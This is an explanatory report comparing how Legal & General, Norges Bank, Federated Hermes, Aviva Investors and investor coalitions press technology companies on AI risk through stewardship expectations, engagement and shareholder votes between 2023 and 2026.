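# How Legal & General and other large investors press companies on AI risk

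## What does Legal & General ask of companies on AI, and how does it press them?

Legal & General is a British insurance and investment group. Its asset management business (L&G, formerly Legal & General Investment Management, or LGIM) manages about £1.2 trillion for clients and owns shares in most of the world's big listed companies. In October 2023 it published a short list of what it expects companies to do about artificial intelligence. It has since discussed AI with some of the largest American technology companies and voted against the advice of several of their boards.

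### How shareholders influence companies

An asset owner is an institution with money to invest for the long term, such as a pension fund or a sovereign wealth fund. An asset manager such as L&G invests that money for a fee, and usually also talks to the companies and casts the votes. This use of an owner's rights and influence is called stewardship. L&G's stewardship team had 26 members in April 2024, according to the Legal & General press release *LGIM dials up engagement on nature, health and AI* (2024). In 2023 the team cast 149,000 votes at 15,580 meetings. That is more than 5,700 votes per member, which is only possible with standing policies.

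Much of the work is engagement, which means talking with a company to try to change what it does or discloses. Shareholders also vote at the annual meeting, where they elect directors, approve executive pay and decide on any proposals from other shareholders. In the United States, a shareholder proposal usually does not bind the board, even if it wins a majority. Investors value it mainly as a public count of how many owners are unhappy.

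Some companies have dual-class shares, which give some holders, usually founders, more votes per share than everyone else. Alphabet, the parent of Google, has a class of shares with ten votes each, and its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half of all votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a similar majority at Meta. At both companies, most shareholders other than the controlling insiders have voted to end the arrangement. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* points out that the proposals still failed because of the share structures they aimed to remove.

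L&G cannot easily sell its shares in a company it is unhappy with, because much of its share portfolio sits in index funds, which promise clients the return of a whole market and so have to hold roughly what the market holds. Leaving out a company creates a gap between the fund's return and the index's, which managers call tracking error. L&G's Future World funds do exclude some companies over their climate record, but they have a preset limit on tracking error. Once a fund reaches that limit, L&G reduces its holding in the company but does not sell all of it. Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft are among the largest companies in any broad index, so dropping them would use up such a limit very quickly. L&G also doubts that selling does much good. LGIM's *Active ownership* (2024), its account of its stewardship in 2023, called divestment "a blunt and often ineffective tool" that can lead investors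 to overlook the problem they meant to solve.

L&G describes itself in the same document as a "universal owner", with a £1.2 trillion slice of the global economy. Suppose, for illustration, that an investor owns 1% of every listed company. One of them rushes out an AI product, which adds £2 billion to its own value and costs the other companies £5 billion in fraud and disruption. The investor gains £20 million on the first holding and loses £50 million on the rest, so it has a financial reason to object to a launch that would benefit a shareholder who owned only the first company. The argument matters most for system-level risks, which threaten the economy or society as a whole and which no single company has much reason to prevent alone.

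Frontier AI risk belongs in that group. The term covers severe harm from the most capable AI systems. Someone might use one to mount a devastating attack, people might lose control of one, or one might fail in many places at once. Much of what investors ask of companies on AI concerns other things, such as privacy, bias, jobs and electricity, so it helps to separate those from frontier risk when judging what L&G has done.

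### The 2023 expectations

L&G's list first appeared in "How we'll press for safe AI", an article by John Hoeppner, its head of US stewardship. LGIM's *CIO autumn update* (2023), a briefing for professional clients, carried the full text. Hoeppner began by acknowledging that AI "raises the prospect of cataclysmic risks for humanity", but said the team were optimists. He then named more familiar risks: data privacy and security, breaches of regulation, disruption to critical infrastructure, upheaval for workers, intellectual property, reputation, and trust in the information people rely on.

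On governance, L&G asks a company to name a board member or committee accountable for overseeing AI risk and strategy. It wants boards to be trained at least once a year on the AI risks specific to their business, and suggests they consider using outside experts to keep up.

On risk management, Legal & General asks companies to assess the safety of their products, including human rights risks, across the whole business cycle, from upstream inputs such as data to the clients who use the systems. Companies should identify which of their AI systems or inputs are high-risk and describe how they are reducing the risk or plan to. Those exposed to high-risk systems should consider third-party assessments in addition to their own. People harmed by an AI system should have a reasonable way to complain or seek a remedy.

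L&G also wants AI systems to be explainable, by which it means that the board and the relevant parts of the business should be able to describe a system's inputs, processes and outputs. A company could meet this standard without knowing why a system produced one answer and not another, which is the much harder question researchers try to answer when they study neural networks.

On transparency, Legal & General asks only two things of companies. They should regularly disclose their governance policies and risk processes, and make clear to customers or civil society when a service uses AI.

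One expectation in the October article is missing from the list in the LGIM annual report six months later. L&G had asked companies to build trust by seeking the views of outside groups and civil society on high-risk systems. It gave no reason for the omission, which may mean nothing, since the later list is described as a summary.

L&G asks companies only to "consider" outside assessment. That wording matters more for frontier AI risk, because an independent test of a powerful model is one of the few checks on a developer that does not depend on the developer's word. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a survey by the American shareholder advocacy group Majority Action, describes independent assessments and audits as an expectation of both L&G and Norway's sovereign wealth fund manager. That is firmer than L&G's own wording. L&G's list also does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities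 before release, protection of a model against theft, or conditions under which a developer should stop. On a generous reading, "product safety risk assessments" could cover all of these, but a company could satisfy that phrase with much less. L&G does not define "high-risk" either.

L&G divides companies into those that make AI systems and those that use them, and scrutinises the makers more closely because it expects them to carry more AI-related liabilities. It also suggests that companies devote resources in proportion to their exposure. Focusing on the makers is sensible for an investor with thousands of holdings and a small team. But L&G bases this focus on the liability a company might face, which is narrower than the harm the company might do to everybody else, and the universal owner argument is about that wider harm.

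Hoeppner wrote in the LGIM article that L&G would at first find it difficult to tell whether companies were meeting its expectations, because they disclosed little and the firms that sell data to investors were still working out what to measure. L&G hoped to prompt action by making its expectations public, and companies that fell short could expect it to escalate.

L&G's other campaigns show how much that difficulty matters. For three years it voted against companies in Japan's TOPIX 100 share index that had no women on their boards. According to Legal & General, the last of these companies announced in September 2023 that it would appoint one. Others were pressing Japanese companies on governance too, so L&G cannot claim all the credit. But anyone can count the women on a board, and a company knows exactly what will end the votes against it. Nothing on the AI list is that easy to check,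 except perhaps whether a board has named somebody responsible.

### Talks with Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft

In 2023 L&G engaged with what it called the four largest US technology firms building AI systems as products: Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The AI section of the LGIM annual report is one page long and consists almost entirely of the list of expectations. L&G did not describe there what it asked each company, how the company answered, or whether anything changed.

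L&G gives such accounts when it has them. The same report describes how it objected to the Dutch insurer Aegon's plan to move its legal home to Bermuda because this would weaken shareholders' rights. L&G met the chief executive twice in September 2023, and Aegon announced better terms on 15 September, a day after the last of the talks. The two main proxy advisers (firms that recommend how investors should vote) had also opposed the original plan. Readers can see what L&G asked for, how it pressed Aegon and what resulted, and can judge how much L&G contributed, which they can't do for its AI talks that year.

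In 2024, L&G continued to engage with the same four companies, according to *Governance*, a page on its website. The page repeats the themes of the 2023 list and doesn't include the companies' replies or any results. L&G counted 4,399 engagements on all subjects that year, 3,720 of them in writing. The top four topics were climate change (3,174), human rights (440), capital management (245) and strategy (201). AI's absence from the top four is weak evidence that L&G neglected it, since a few serious conversations with four companies would not show up in a count dominated by mass letters on climate.

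LGIM's *Quarterly engagement report* (2024) includes no vote on AI in its governance pages, although it covers April to June, when Alphabet, Amazon and Meta hold their annual meetings. Those pages cover pay at the London Stock Exchange Group, Deutsche Bank and Tesla, and a fight over board seats at Disney. L&G explains whom it met about the Disney vote and why it backed the activist investor Nelson Peltz.

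Majority Action takes a more favourable view. It places L&G among the European and British investors that lead on AI stewardship, and describes their engagements as "sophisticated". This is fair by comparison with other investors, since the same survey found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. L&G has published its expectations and presumably held the meetings, but the public record does not show whether the meetings influenced any of the four companies. Private talks may well have achieved things that neither side wished to announce, but outsiders, including L&G's own clients, cannot credit L&G for them.

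### What happens when dialogue fails

The LGIM annual report describes a set order of steps that L&G follows when companies do not respond. L&G starts by publishing its minimum expectations. It may then vote against the company, engage with it jointly with other investors, and announce its views before a meeting. As a last resort, it may file its own shareholder proposal or sell its shares.

L&G took the first step on AI in October 2023. Its 2023 expectations do not specify which failures would lead it to vote against a director, and its accounts of its AI work in 2023 and 2024 mention no director it opposed on those grounds. Other investors have been more specific. According to Majority Action, Railpen, which runs the pension scheme of Britain's railway workers, says in its voting policy that it will consider opposing the responsible director where there is evidence of "egregious social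 impact" and inadequate governance of AI.

L&G does vote against directors at some of the companies that matter most for AI, but it does so because it believes control of a company should match the money invested in it. In 2022 it wrote to more than 160 US companies whose shares carried unequal votes, and in 2023 it began opposing the re-election of the board chair, or another senior director, at US companies with dual-class shares. The policy exempts companies that plan to put a time limit on the structure or let shareholders vote regularly on keeping it. L&G applied the policy against 265 companies in the first year. It also made exceptions, such as supporting Mastercard's chair after learning that the company's second class of shares had no votes and made up less than 1% of the total.

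Unlike Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have the dual-class shares that the policy targets. Votes over these shares could affect AI only indirectly. If L&G and its allies ever won equal voting rights, other shareholders could outvote the founders on AI as on any other issue. The votes are not a judgement on how anyone handles AI, and at Meta they cannot remove Zuckerberg, who is the chair.

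The clearest case of escalation over AI came at Apple. The pension trust of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, filed a proposal for Apple's annual meeting in early 2024. It asked Apple to report on how it used AI in its business and to disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal raised concerns about privacy, faked media in elections and the effect on jobs, according to City A.M.'s *Apple faces major UK investor rebellion over lack of AI transparency*. Apple told shareholders to vote against the proposal, arguing that it was too broad.

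L&G announced beforehand that it would vote in favour. It complained that Apple "discloses very little about its approach to managing AI-related risks", and that this left the company behind its peers and more exposed to regulators. L&G explicitly linked the decision to its published expectations. City A.M.'s *Legal and General hits out at Apple's plan* reported that L&G had already held discussions with Apple, as had another British manager, Abrdn, but that Apple refused to commit to disclosing more. It is unclear from the article whether the two held those discussions together, which would count as joint engagement.

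The proposal won 37.53% of the vote, according to *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*, an entry in the database of the UN-supported Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). Sustainable Investor's *Apple AI proposal galvanises investors* reports that L&G was then Apple's tenth-largest shareholder and that the eighth-largest, Norges Bank Investment Management, voted the same way as L&G.

The vote was in character for L&G, which in 2023 backed 92% of the shareholder resolutions that the campaign group ShareAction reviewed. Announcing it in advance was more significant, because L&G does so only for votes it considers critical or that form part of a particular campaign. The published expectation, the talks, the refusal and the public vote are all on record. But when L&G listed Apple among the companies it had engaged with in 2024, it did not say whether Apple had made any concessions.

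L&G's accounts of its AI work mention no AI proposal that it filed itself, though it is willing to file on other subjects. In 2023 it co-filed a proposal asking McDonald's to follow World Health Organization guidelines on antibiotics in farm animals, which received 18% of the vote. When McDonald's did not act, L&G filed it again for 2024 with the French manager Amundi and The Shareholder Commons, a group that campaigns on system-level risk. The US securities regulator allowed McDonald's to leave it off the ballot, according to LGIM's quarterly report. L&G then voted for a similar proposal from an order of Benedictine nuns and joined a wider investor campaign on antibiotics in fast food. It has shown considerably less persistence in public over AI. It had not sold all its shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta either, and was still voting them in 2026.

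### The 2026 votes on AI and emissions

The proposals in those 2026 votes asked each of the three companies to explain how it would keep its earlier promise to cut greenhouse gas emissions as its AI data centres used more electricity. Andrea Ranger of Trillium Asset Management, an American firm that specialises in responsible investment, argued that the companies risked undermining their commitments just when long-term discipline mattered most. All three boards replied that they already published the relevant information, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

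L&G supported all three proposals, and all three failed. It reserved its criticism for Meta. *Legal & General Says Meta Isn't Doing Enough to Keep AI Clean* (Marsh and Quinson, 2026) reports, from L&G's engagement report for the second quarter, that L&G compared Meta with its peers and concluded that it could better explain how it weighs "speed to power", the rush to get electricity to new data centres, against the need for that power to be clean and reliable. L&G wanted Meta to explain what role gas would play, both from the grid and from generators on its own sites. It also asked for more action on emissions from making the capital goods Meta buys to expand.

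These requests are more specific than any on the 2023 list. L&G had a benchmark, named a company that fell short of it, and identified the missing information. It could do this because companies have reported emissions under common standards for years, and because L&G has more practice with climate than with any other subject. The requests do not cover the safety of the AI systems that the data centres run.

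Meta later disclosed that its emissions had risen 45% in 2025 as it built AI infrastructure, and by November 2026 it was reconsidering its climate goal, according to Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*. The vote came too late to prevent the 2025 rise, but Meta was reconsidering the goal nearly six months after L&G and other shareholders had asked how it planned to meet its commitment.

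## What do Norges Bank, Federated Hermes and Aviva Investors ask, and how does Legal & General compare?

The London business of Federated Hermes, an American asset manager, published a position on AI in 2019, and Norges Bank Investment Management published one in August 2023, two months before L&G did. Aviva Investors, the asset management arm of the British insurer Aviva, has said much less about AI, and gives it part of one sentence in its review of the 2026 voting season.

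### Norges Bank Investment Management

Norges Bank Investment Management (Norges Bank) runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world. The fund owns about 1.5% of all listed shares, in some 7,200 companies, according to RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks*. It is therefore a universal owner in the same sense as L&G.

Norges Bank Investment Management's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, and its governance chief, Carine Smith Ihenacho, set out its view of responsible AI in 2023. They hold the board accountable for how a company develops and uses AI. They want directors to weigh the commercial case for a new system against the risks to people and wider society, and to have enough expertise for the company's exposure to AI. They say companies that develop or own AI systems bear "a particular responsibility".

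Tangen and Smith Ihenacho say companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their AI systems, and how the systems "align with human values and intent". Companies should also give auditors or regulators enough information to check a system for themselves. To manage risk, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho ask companies to evaluate a system's limitations and the consequences if it fails, ensure effective human oversight and control, and add controls to systems that could pose particularly severe risks. They also want independent verification and regular audits.

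Norges Bank's view, unlike L&G's list, covers regulation. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho argue that the fund would benefit from comprehensive rules on AI, encourage developers to deal openly with regulators, and promise that Norges Bank will support new standards. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* shows little sign of this support. Norges Bank answered 34 public consultations that year, on corporate reporting, governance, shareholder rights, and climate and nature disclosure. It does not approach members of parliament or foreign governments, which rules out much of the work of getting an AI law passed.

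The 2023 text is also only a "view", which is less formal than the expectations Norges Bank assesses companies against when it votes on environmental and social proposals. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Consumer interests* discusses AI and repeats the requests for human oversight and for additional controls on the riskiest systems, but it leaves out independent verification and alignment with human values. Norges Bank refers readers to the 2023 view for more information, so it has not dropped those two requests, but they have a lower standing than its expectations on climate or human rights.

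In August 2024, Smith Ihenacho told Reuters, in an interview carried by the Cyprus Mail, that "a lot of competence building" still had to happen on boards. She did not think every board needed an AI expert, but said directors as a group should know how the company uses AI, whether it is high or low risk, and where customers encounter it. Norges Bank had by then shared its view with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings. It was concentrating on health care and big technology companies, and mostly asked the technology companies whether the board was involved and whether they had a proper policy. The answers can show whether anybody is in charge, but a company could answer both questions well and still release a dangerous product.

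Technology made up 26% of Norges Bank's shareholdings by value in mid-2024, and nine of its ten largest holdings were technology companies. These holdings give it good access to the companies' boards and a reason to care about a badly handled product, but also a reason not to slow the companies down. Smith Ihenacho said the fund did not want to discourage the use of AI.

It is hard to tell how much Norges Bank has talked to companies about AI since then. It discussed governance and sustainability at 1,498 meetings in 2025. Its breakdown by topic shows 863 on capital management, 422 on climate change and 16 on data privacy, but does not list AI separately. Norges Bank treats responsible AI as part of consumer interests, which came up at 97 meetings, so some of those may have covered AI. In its account of the year's dialogue and voting, Norges Bank names no company that changed how it handles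 AI.

Norges Bank Investment Management has tried to measure its influence on companies' climate targets. It compared 59 companies that it had pressed to adopt net-zero targets with similar companies it had not engaged. Of the 59, 17% adopted science-based targets, a higher rate than in the comparison groups. Norges Bank chose which companies to engage, so it may have picked ones that were more likely to adopt targets anyway. To run even this rough test for AI, an investor would first have to choose an outcome that can be counted, as net-zero targets can.

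Norges Bank Investment Management's votes are easier to follow, because it publishes them five days before each meeting. At Microsoft in 2024, it supported a proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation. It opposed one on where Microsoft gets its training data, because it saw no significant gaps in the company's management or reporting of the issue. It also opposed one on the use of AI in oil and gas production, which it did not consider a material risk.

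In May 2026 Norges Bank Investment Management backed five of the ten shareholder proposals at Meta, including one for an assessment of AI and data privacy, according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment*. The fund opposed a proposal on the risks of using outside data improperly to develop AI, again because it saw no significant gaps, and voted to re-elect Mark Zuckerberg.

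A week later it supported all three proposals at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and companies. Two of the proposals concerned human rights and one concerned political contributions. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026) calls this support exceptional for a fund that generally backs management. The fund had little chance of changing the result, because it held 0.89% of the votes and three of the founders control the company.

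Norges Bank Investment Management cast one vote that directly concerned a frontier developer. It opposed a proposal to authorise Tesla's board to invest company money in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and published no reason. An investor might object to such a deal because Musk would be on both sides of it, so the vote is not evidence of concern about safety.

Norges Bank backed 73 sustainability proposals overall in 2025, down from 160 the year before, IPE reported. The bank attributed the drop to weaker proposals. It also opposed directors at 35 companies with heightened sustainability risks, 28 over environmental risks and seven over social ones, but has no stated policy of opposing directors over AI.

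### Federated Hermes

Federated Hermes does two kinds of stewardship. Its EOS service talks to companies and handles votes for other institutions, such as pension funds, which own the shares and set the voting policies. Its fund teams manage money themselves, and can buy or sell a company's shares as well as talk to it.

EOS has revised its 2019 paper twice, most recently in Federated Hermes' *Digital Governance Principles* (2025). It wants boards to include directors with a strong understanding of changing technology, and suggests an ethics committee chaired by a board member. It recommends independent third-party audits of AI systems and executive pay tied to targets for digital governance. It also encourages companies to disclose their lobbying on AI.

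The most unusual request is for "no-go areas", meaning technologies and uses that a company rules out in advance as unethical or too risky. This is the closest any of the four investors comes to asking a developer when it would stop. EOS's examples are much more modest. It says companies should never mislead users into thinking they are talking to a human, should require labels on deepfakes, and should consider banning the use of facial recognition to track people in public. EOS mentions artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but only as a reason to put good governance in place early. The principle of no-go areas is broad enough that an investor could reasonably use it to ask a frontier developer which capabilities it would refuse to release.

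EOS used these principles to assess AI proposals in the first half of 2026, according to Barnes and El Moufti (2026), who work there. Following its clients' policies, it supported the proposal on outside data at Meta that Norges Bank opposed. It also supported a proposal asking Walmart how automation would affect its workers, and others on the use of AI at Canada's largest banks. It opposed a proposal on bias in IBM's models after reviewing the company's practices and drawing on earlier talks. EOS also checks whether boards are competent on AI at companies that have received no proposal.

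In 2024 it commented on a draft AI policy at GSK, the British drug company, on behalf of the pension manager Brunel. GSK included the comments on oversight and reporting in the final version, according to Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance*. Pensions for Purpose's *Engagement case study* (2024) describes similar work with the Bank of Montreal on the ethical use of AI. Both companies use AI in their business but are not known for building frontier models. A drug company can improve a policy document fairly easily, so the GSK case is weak evidence of how Alphabet or Meta would respond to a request that delayed a product.

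The Federated Hermes team that runs a fund of small and medium-sized companies, 46 of them in mid-2025, has the most developed approach to AI of any fund team. *Global SMID Engagement 2025 H1 Report* (2025) describes its Responsible AI Assessment Framework. The team first looks at what a company uses AI for and how risky those uses are for the company and society, then scores the company on twelve measures. Five concern knowledge, such as the board's capability and whether the company seeks input from users. Four concern daily work, including whether the company has a public AI policy and whether staff incentives fit it. The last three are internal reporting, external reporting and periodic external audits. The team rates the company from "Highly Advanced" to "Immature" and can use 29 further questions to help decide what to raise with it.

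The team prefers to engage application software companies, which turn AI models into products for businesses and consumers. In 2025 it bought shares in two of them, Tyler Technologies and Samsara. It argues that most of AI's effects on society will come through these products, whose makers design the user interface, the safeguards and the rules for handling data. Smaller companies also give investors better access to management.

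This argument works well for harms that depend on how a business uses AI, such as a biased decision about a loan or a benefit claim. It is weaker for frontier AI risk. A software firm that builds on somebody else's model cannot protect that model from theft, and usually has no say in whether the developer tests it for dangerous capabilities. The choice also follows from the fund's mandate, since a fund that invests in smaller companies would not buy Alphabet or Microsoft whatever its managers thought of them.

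The team lists "AI safety and oversight" among its five themes, but the questions for management in Federated Hermes' *AI revolution needs shift in engagement focus* (2025) are about energy use, jobs and workforce diversity, and none covers how a company knows its AI is safe. In Federated Hermes' *Global SMID Equity Engagement* (2026), which introduces the fund's annual report for 2025, the team called engagement on AI essential but gave no example of a company that had changed as a result.

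### Aviva Investors

Aviva Investors decides each shareholder proposal on its merits. In its review of the 2025 season, *The power of governance* (2025), it said it considers the company's situation, its own past talks with the company and its experience as a shareholder. The review has no example on AI, but one on pay shows how this works. Campaigners put similar proposals on staff wages to three British retailers. Aviva Investors supported the one at JD Sports, abstained at Next, where it found managers receptive, and opposed the one at Marks & Spencer, which already paid its direct employees the wage the campaigners wanted.

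Aviva Investors (2026) reported more proposals to improve the governance of AI, which it "widely supported". It backed 45.6% of all governance proposals in the first half of 2026, up from 33.1% a year earlier, and gave AI as one of the reasons for the rise. It did not name the companies or say how many of the AI proposals it supported.

Aviva Investors' support for social proposals fell over the same period, from 36.3% to 24.6%. Other investors count questions about AI and jobs or human rights as social issues, so how Aviva Investors classifies AI proposals could affect what these percentages seem to show. Neither review sets out what Aviva Investors expects of companies that make or use AI. Aviva Investors reports voting against directors over climate, nature and diversity, but does not list AI as a reason.

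### How L&G compares

The table covers what each investor has published in the documents discussed so far.

| | L&G | Norges Bank | Federated Hermes | Aviva Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Makers or users of AI** | Both, with closer scrutiny of makers | Both, with particular responsibility on makers | EOS engages both; the small-company fund prefers application software firms | No stated focus |
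| **Independent audit** | Companies exposed to high-risk systems should consider outside assessment | AI systems and risk processes should have independent verification and regular audits | EOS recommends outside audits; the fund scores companies on them | No stated position |
| **Human oversight and control** | Not on its list | Companies should ensure both | EOS wants technical, legal and ethical expertise in the teams that oversee models; the fund scores oversight procedures | No stated position |
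| **Named triggers for votes against directors** | None for AI | None for AI; opposes directors over material failures of oversight | None for AI; EOS clients' policies oppose directors over egregious human rights harm without remedy | None for AI |
| **Reported outcomes** | None from its AI talks | None on AI | GSK used EOS's comments in its AI policy | None on AI |

L&G asks for less than Norges Bank on outside checks. A board could discuss an outside assessment, decide against it and still have done what L&G asked. Norges Bank calls for independent verification and regular audits, and does not limit them to high-risk systems.

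Norges Bank presumably does not want an outside check on every spam filter at 7,200 companies, as a literal reading would require, because it also asks for risk management to be proportionate. Companies are left to judge which systems matter. Norges Bank does not specify who should do the checking, what standard they should use, or whether the check should happen before release. A developer could hire a consultancy to review its paperwork once a year and claim to have met the request. Norges Bank's wording is still considerably better, because a company that has had no outside check has clearly failed to meet it.

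Norges Bank's phrase about human values and intent is close to what researchers call alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. L&G asks only that the board and relevant staff can describe a system's inputs, processes and outputs. For a video app, it would be enough for them to say that the app takes in what people have watched, ranks clips by how long they are likely to hold attention, and shows the top ten. Norges Bank's wording also raises the question of whether viewers want an app that maximises their time on it. But Norges Bank asks a company to explain how a system aligns with human values, which is easier than demonstrating that it does, and doesn't specify whose values count.

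Norges Bank's stricter wording has not made it more willing to vote for AI proposals. L&G supported the proposal on Microsoft's training data that Norges Bank opposed, and which won 36% of the vote, as Railpen reports. L&G also backed all three 2026 proposals on AI and emissions, as did EOS under its clients' policies. Norges Bank declined to support at least one such proposal because it saw no significant gaps in what the company was doing. Opposing a proposal can be reasonable when the company already discloses enough, but L&G and Norges Bank voted differently on the same Microsoft disclosures. A company therefore cannot predict an investor's vote from that investor's published principles alone.

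### Railpen and the wider market

None of the four has a published rule on when it would withhold its vote from a director over poor handling of AI. Railpen, which looks after £34 billion of pension savings, has one. The rule applies only if the company has had an egregious social impact, has inadequate governance and has failed to meet Railpen's expectations on AI. Adequate governance includes board expertise and robust internal controls, according to the policy as quoted by Majority Action. Railpen may also support shareholder proposals on AI.

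Two American public pension funds, San Francisco's and Vermont's, also have triggers, but theirs depend on harm to shareholders. San Francisco's fund will generally not vote on AI oversight unless there has been a material incident. If a company's AI product spread false medical advice but was very profitable, Railpen could act on the harm to the public, whereas the two American funds would have to wait until it hurt the company. Railpen's approach fits the universal owner argument better, since its members also own shares in the businesses that bear the cost.

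All three funds would act only after something had gone wrong. That can work for privacy or discrimination, where a vote against one director warns others, but it suits frontier AI risk poorly because the first serious failure might be the one investors most needed to prevent. An investor could instead vote against directors for inadequate governance alone, which is visible earlier.

Railpen's AI governance framework is also more specific than L&G's list. It divides companies by how much AI matters to them. Those with high exposure should have a board member with AI expertise, a dedicated budget for managing AI risks and prompt disclosure of incidents. Internal and external auditors should review how the company identifies risks. The principles behind the framework put human safety ahead of revenue and call for ways to override or shut down systems that misbehave. Railpen limited the report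 to short- and medium-term risks because it considered AI's long-term capabilities and risks "virtually unknown", but it promised to keep monitoring the longer-term risks.

Most American investors are further behind. Majority Action found that managers of the largest US funds had no public framework for reducing AI risks in their portfolios. None of the 25 largest American public pension funds mentioned AI in its voting policy, although some had raised it with companies. The California teachers' fund, for example, spoke to executives at 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effects on their workers. Majority Action attributes this lag to political attacks on responsible investment, narrow readings of investors' legal duties and the lack of federal AI law. European investors have had more legal freedom to consider social harm, and the EU's AI Act requires some of what they ask for.

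A manager with no public framework may still question companies in private, and L&G's record shows that publishing one guarantees little. A published framework does give clients a standard to hold the manager to. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have replaced their outside proxy advisers with internal AI systems that help them decide how to vote.

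## How do investors act together on AI, and how have the votes gone?

L&G lists working with other investors among the steps it may take when a company does not respond. A company can more easily put off one investor that owns 1% of its shares than dozens of shareholders making the same request. Investors coordinate on AI through the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, the Principles for Responsible Investment and the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI.

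### The Investor Alliance for Human Rights

Forty-nine members of the Alliance sent a statement to 22 internet, mobile and telecoms companies in January 2019. They urged the companies to use an index from Ranking Digital Rights, according to New America's *Ranking Digital Rights Corporate Accountability Index* (2019). Ranking Digital Rights is a research group that scores companies on their published policies on privacy and free expression. The index lets investors show a company where it discloses less than its rivals.

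The Investor Alliance for Human Rights now coordinates talks with 20 technology and telecoms companies. More than 25 investors take part and meet every quarter, and the lead investors plan their approach with researchers from Ranking Digital Rights, according to the Alliance's *Investor Actions on Digital Rights and AI Accountability*.

The requests come from the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor Statement on Corporate Accountability for Digital Rights* (2021), which 177 investors with $9.3 trillion in assets signed. The investors want companies to adopt a human rights policy overseen by the board, explain how they restrict or shape speech, and give users control over their data. They also want companies to account for harm from algorithms and targeted advertising by publishing where they use algorithms and what rules govern them. The statement predates ChatGPT and mostly concerns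 systems that rank posts and choose advertisements.

Members can escalate by filing shareholder proposals. They filed 15 at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2023, according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *How Will AI Affect Investors?* (2023). Harrington Investments wanted a performance review of Alphabet's audit and compliance committee, because it thought AI needed closer oversight. Trillium asked Alphabet to disclose more about the social impact of its algorithms, and 43% of outside investors voted in favour.

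The Alliance also lobbies governments. In February 2023, 149 investors signed its statement supporting the EU's AI Act, asking legislators to make companies check their AI systems for human rights risks.

### The Principles for Responsible Investment

Investors who sign the PRI's principles promise to consider environmental, social and governance issues when they invest and vote. On AI, the PRI mostly connects its signatories with each other and with guidance from other organisations. It also brings technical experts into investors' discussions and supports private equity investors, according to Abrams, who heads its work on human rights, social and governance issues.

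The PRI's online collaboration platform includes a database of shareholder proposals, where investors can announce how they intend to vote and why. One entry, *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices*, covers a proposal at Alphabet that won 14.29% of the vote. Three investors had announced their support, very few for a company of Alphabet's size, and only one, the Italian manager Anima, gave a reason. The PRI takes no position on the proposals it lists, so any pressure has to come from its signatories.

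### The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their contribution to the UN's development goals, launched the coalition in September 2022 with 32 investors. By November 2025 it had 64 investors, with $11.3 trillion between them, and 14 civil society groups, according to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025). Small groups of investors approach selected companies, using the Alliance's data on what 200 technology companies disclose.

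The coalition asks each company to publish and act on four things:

- ethical principles for the AI it develops, uses or buys
- strong governance and oversight of AI
- the specific tools and programmes that put the principles into practice
- impact assessments, especially of human rights, which examine whom a system could harm and how

Investors also have a longer list of optional questions, which the coalition does not put to every company. It covers whether a company's AI ethics body can veto a product and whether the company can show effective red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These questions are closer to frontier AI risk than anything on L&G's list.

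In the coalition's first phase, 19 of the 44 companies it approached published AI principles for the first time. Some told investors privately that the coalition had prompted or sped up the decision. But ChatGPT appeared two months after the coalition launched and gave every technology company a reason to say something about AI, so many of the 19 might have published principles anyway. The World Benchmarking Alliance itself describes the link as a correlation, and calls principles a "safe" thing to disclose. It also found that as more companies published principles, the share of those companies whose principles mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%.

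Since 2022, 52 of 76 companies have responded to the coalition and 31 have agreed to meet, but it has had least success with several of the companies that matter most for frontier AI risk. Apple, Meta and Nvidia count as unresponsive. Alphabet and Amazon are among the 52, but neither went beyond a cursory acknowledgement in the second phase, which began in 2024. Microsoft, unlike the other American giants, gave investors detailed information and access to its chief responsible AI officer. Some companies, including some that make AI chips, argued that AI systems for end users were not a core part of their business.

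L&G, by contrast, says it engaged with Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in both 2023 and 2024. A shareholder of its size may get meetings that a coalition cannot. But L&G also counts letters as engagements, so these companies may have treated it no better than they treated the coalition.

### Which of the four investors take part

| | L&G | Norges Bank | Federated Hermes | Aviva Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
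| **PRI signatory** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Signed the Alliance's 2021 digital rights statement** | Yes | No | Yes, through EOS | Yes |
| **Signed the Alliance's 2023 statement on the EU AI Act** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Member of the coalition in late 2025** | No | No | No | Yes |

Aviva Investors has published the least about AI of the four but takes part in the most joint work. It is the only one on the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *List of Signatories to the Investor Statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the only one in the coalition. Louise Piffaut of Aviva Investors called the digital rights letter "part of our ongoing engagement with this high-risk sector", according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights.

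A signature alone does not prove much, because 177 investors signed the 2021 statement but only about 25 talk to the companies. Norges Bank did not sign the AI Act statement, which fits its practice of not approaching foreign governments. L&G and Federated Hermes both signed the 2021 statement and have their own stewardship teams, so they may see little need for the coalition. They could still strengthen it, particularly with the companies that ignore it.

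### What shareholders have voted on

AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won 21.4% of the vote on average in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. These three companies receive most of the AI proposals that reach a vote.

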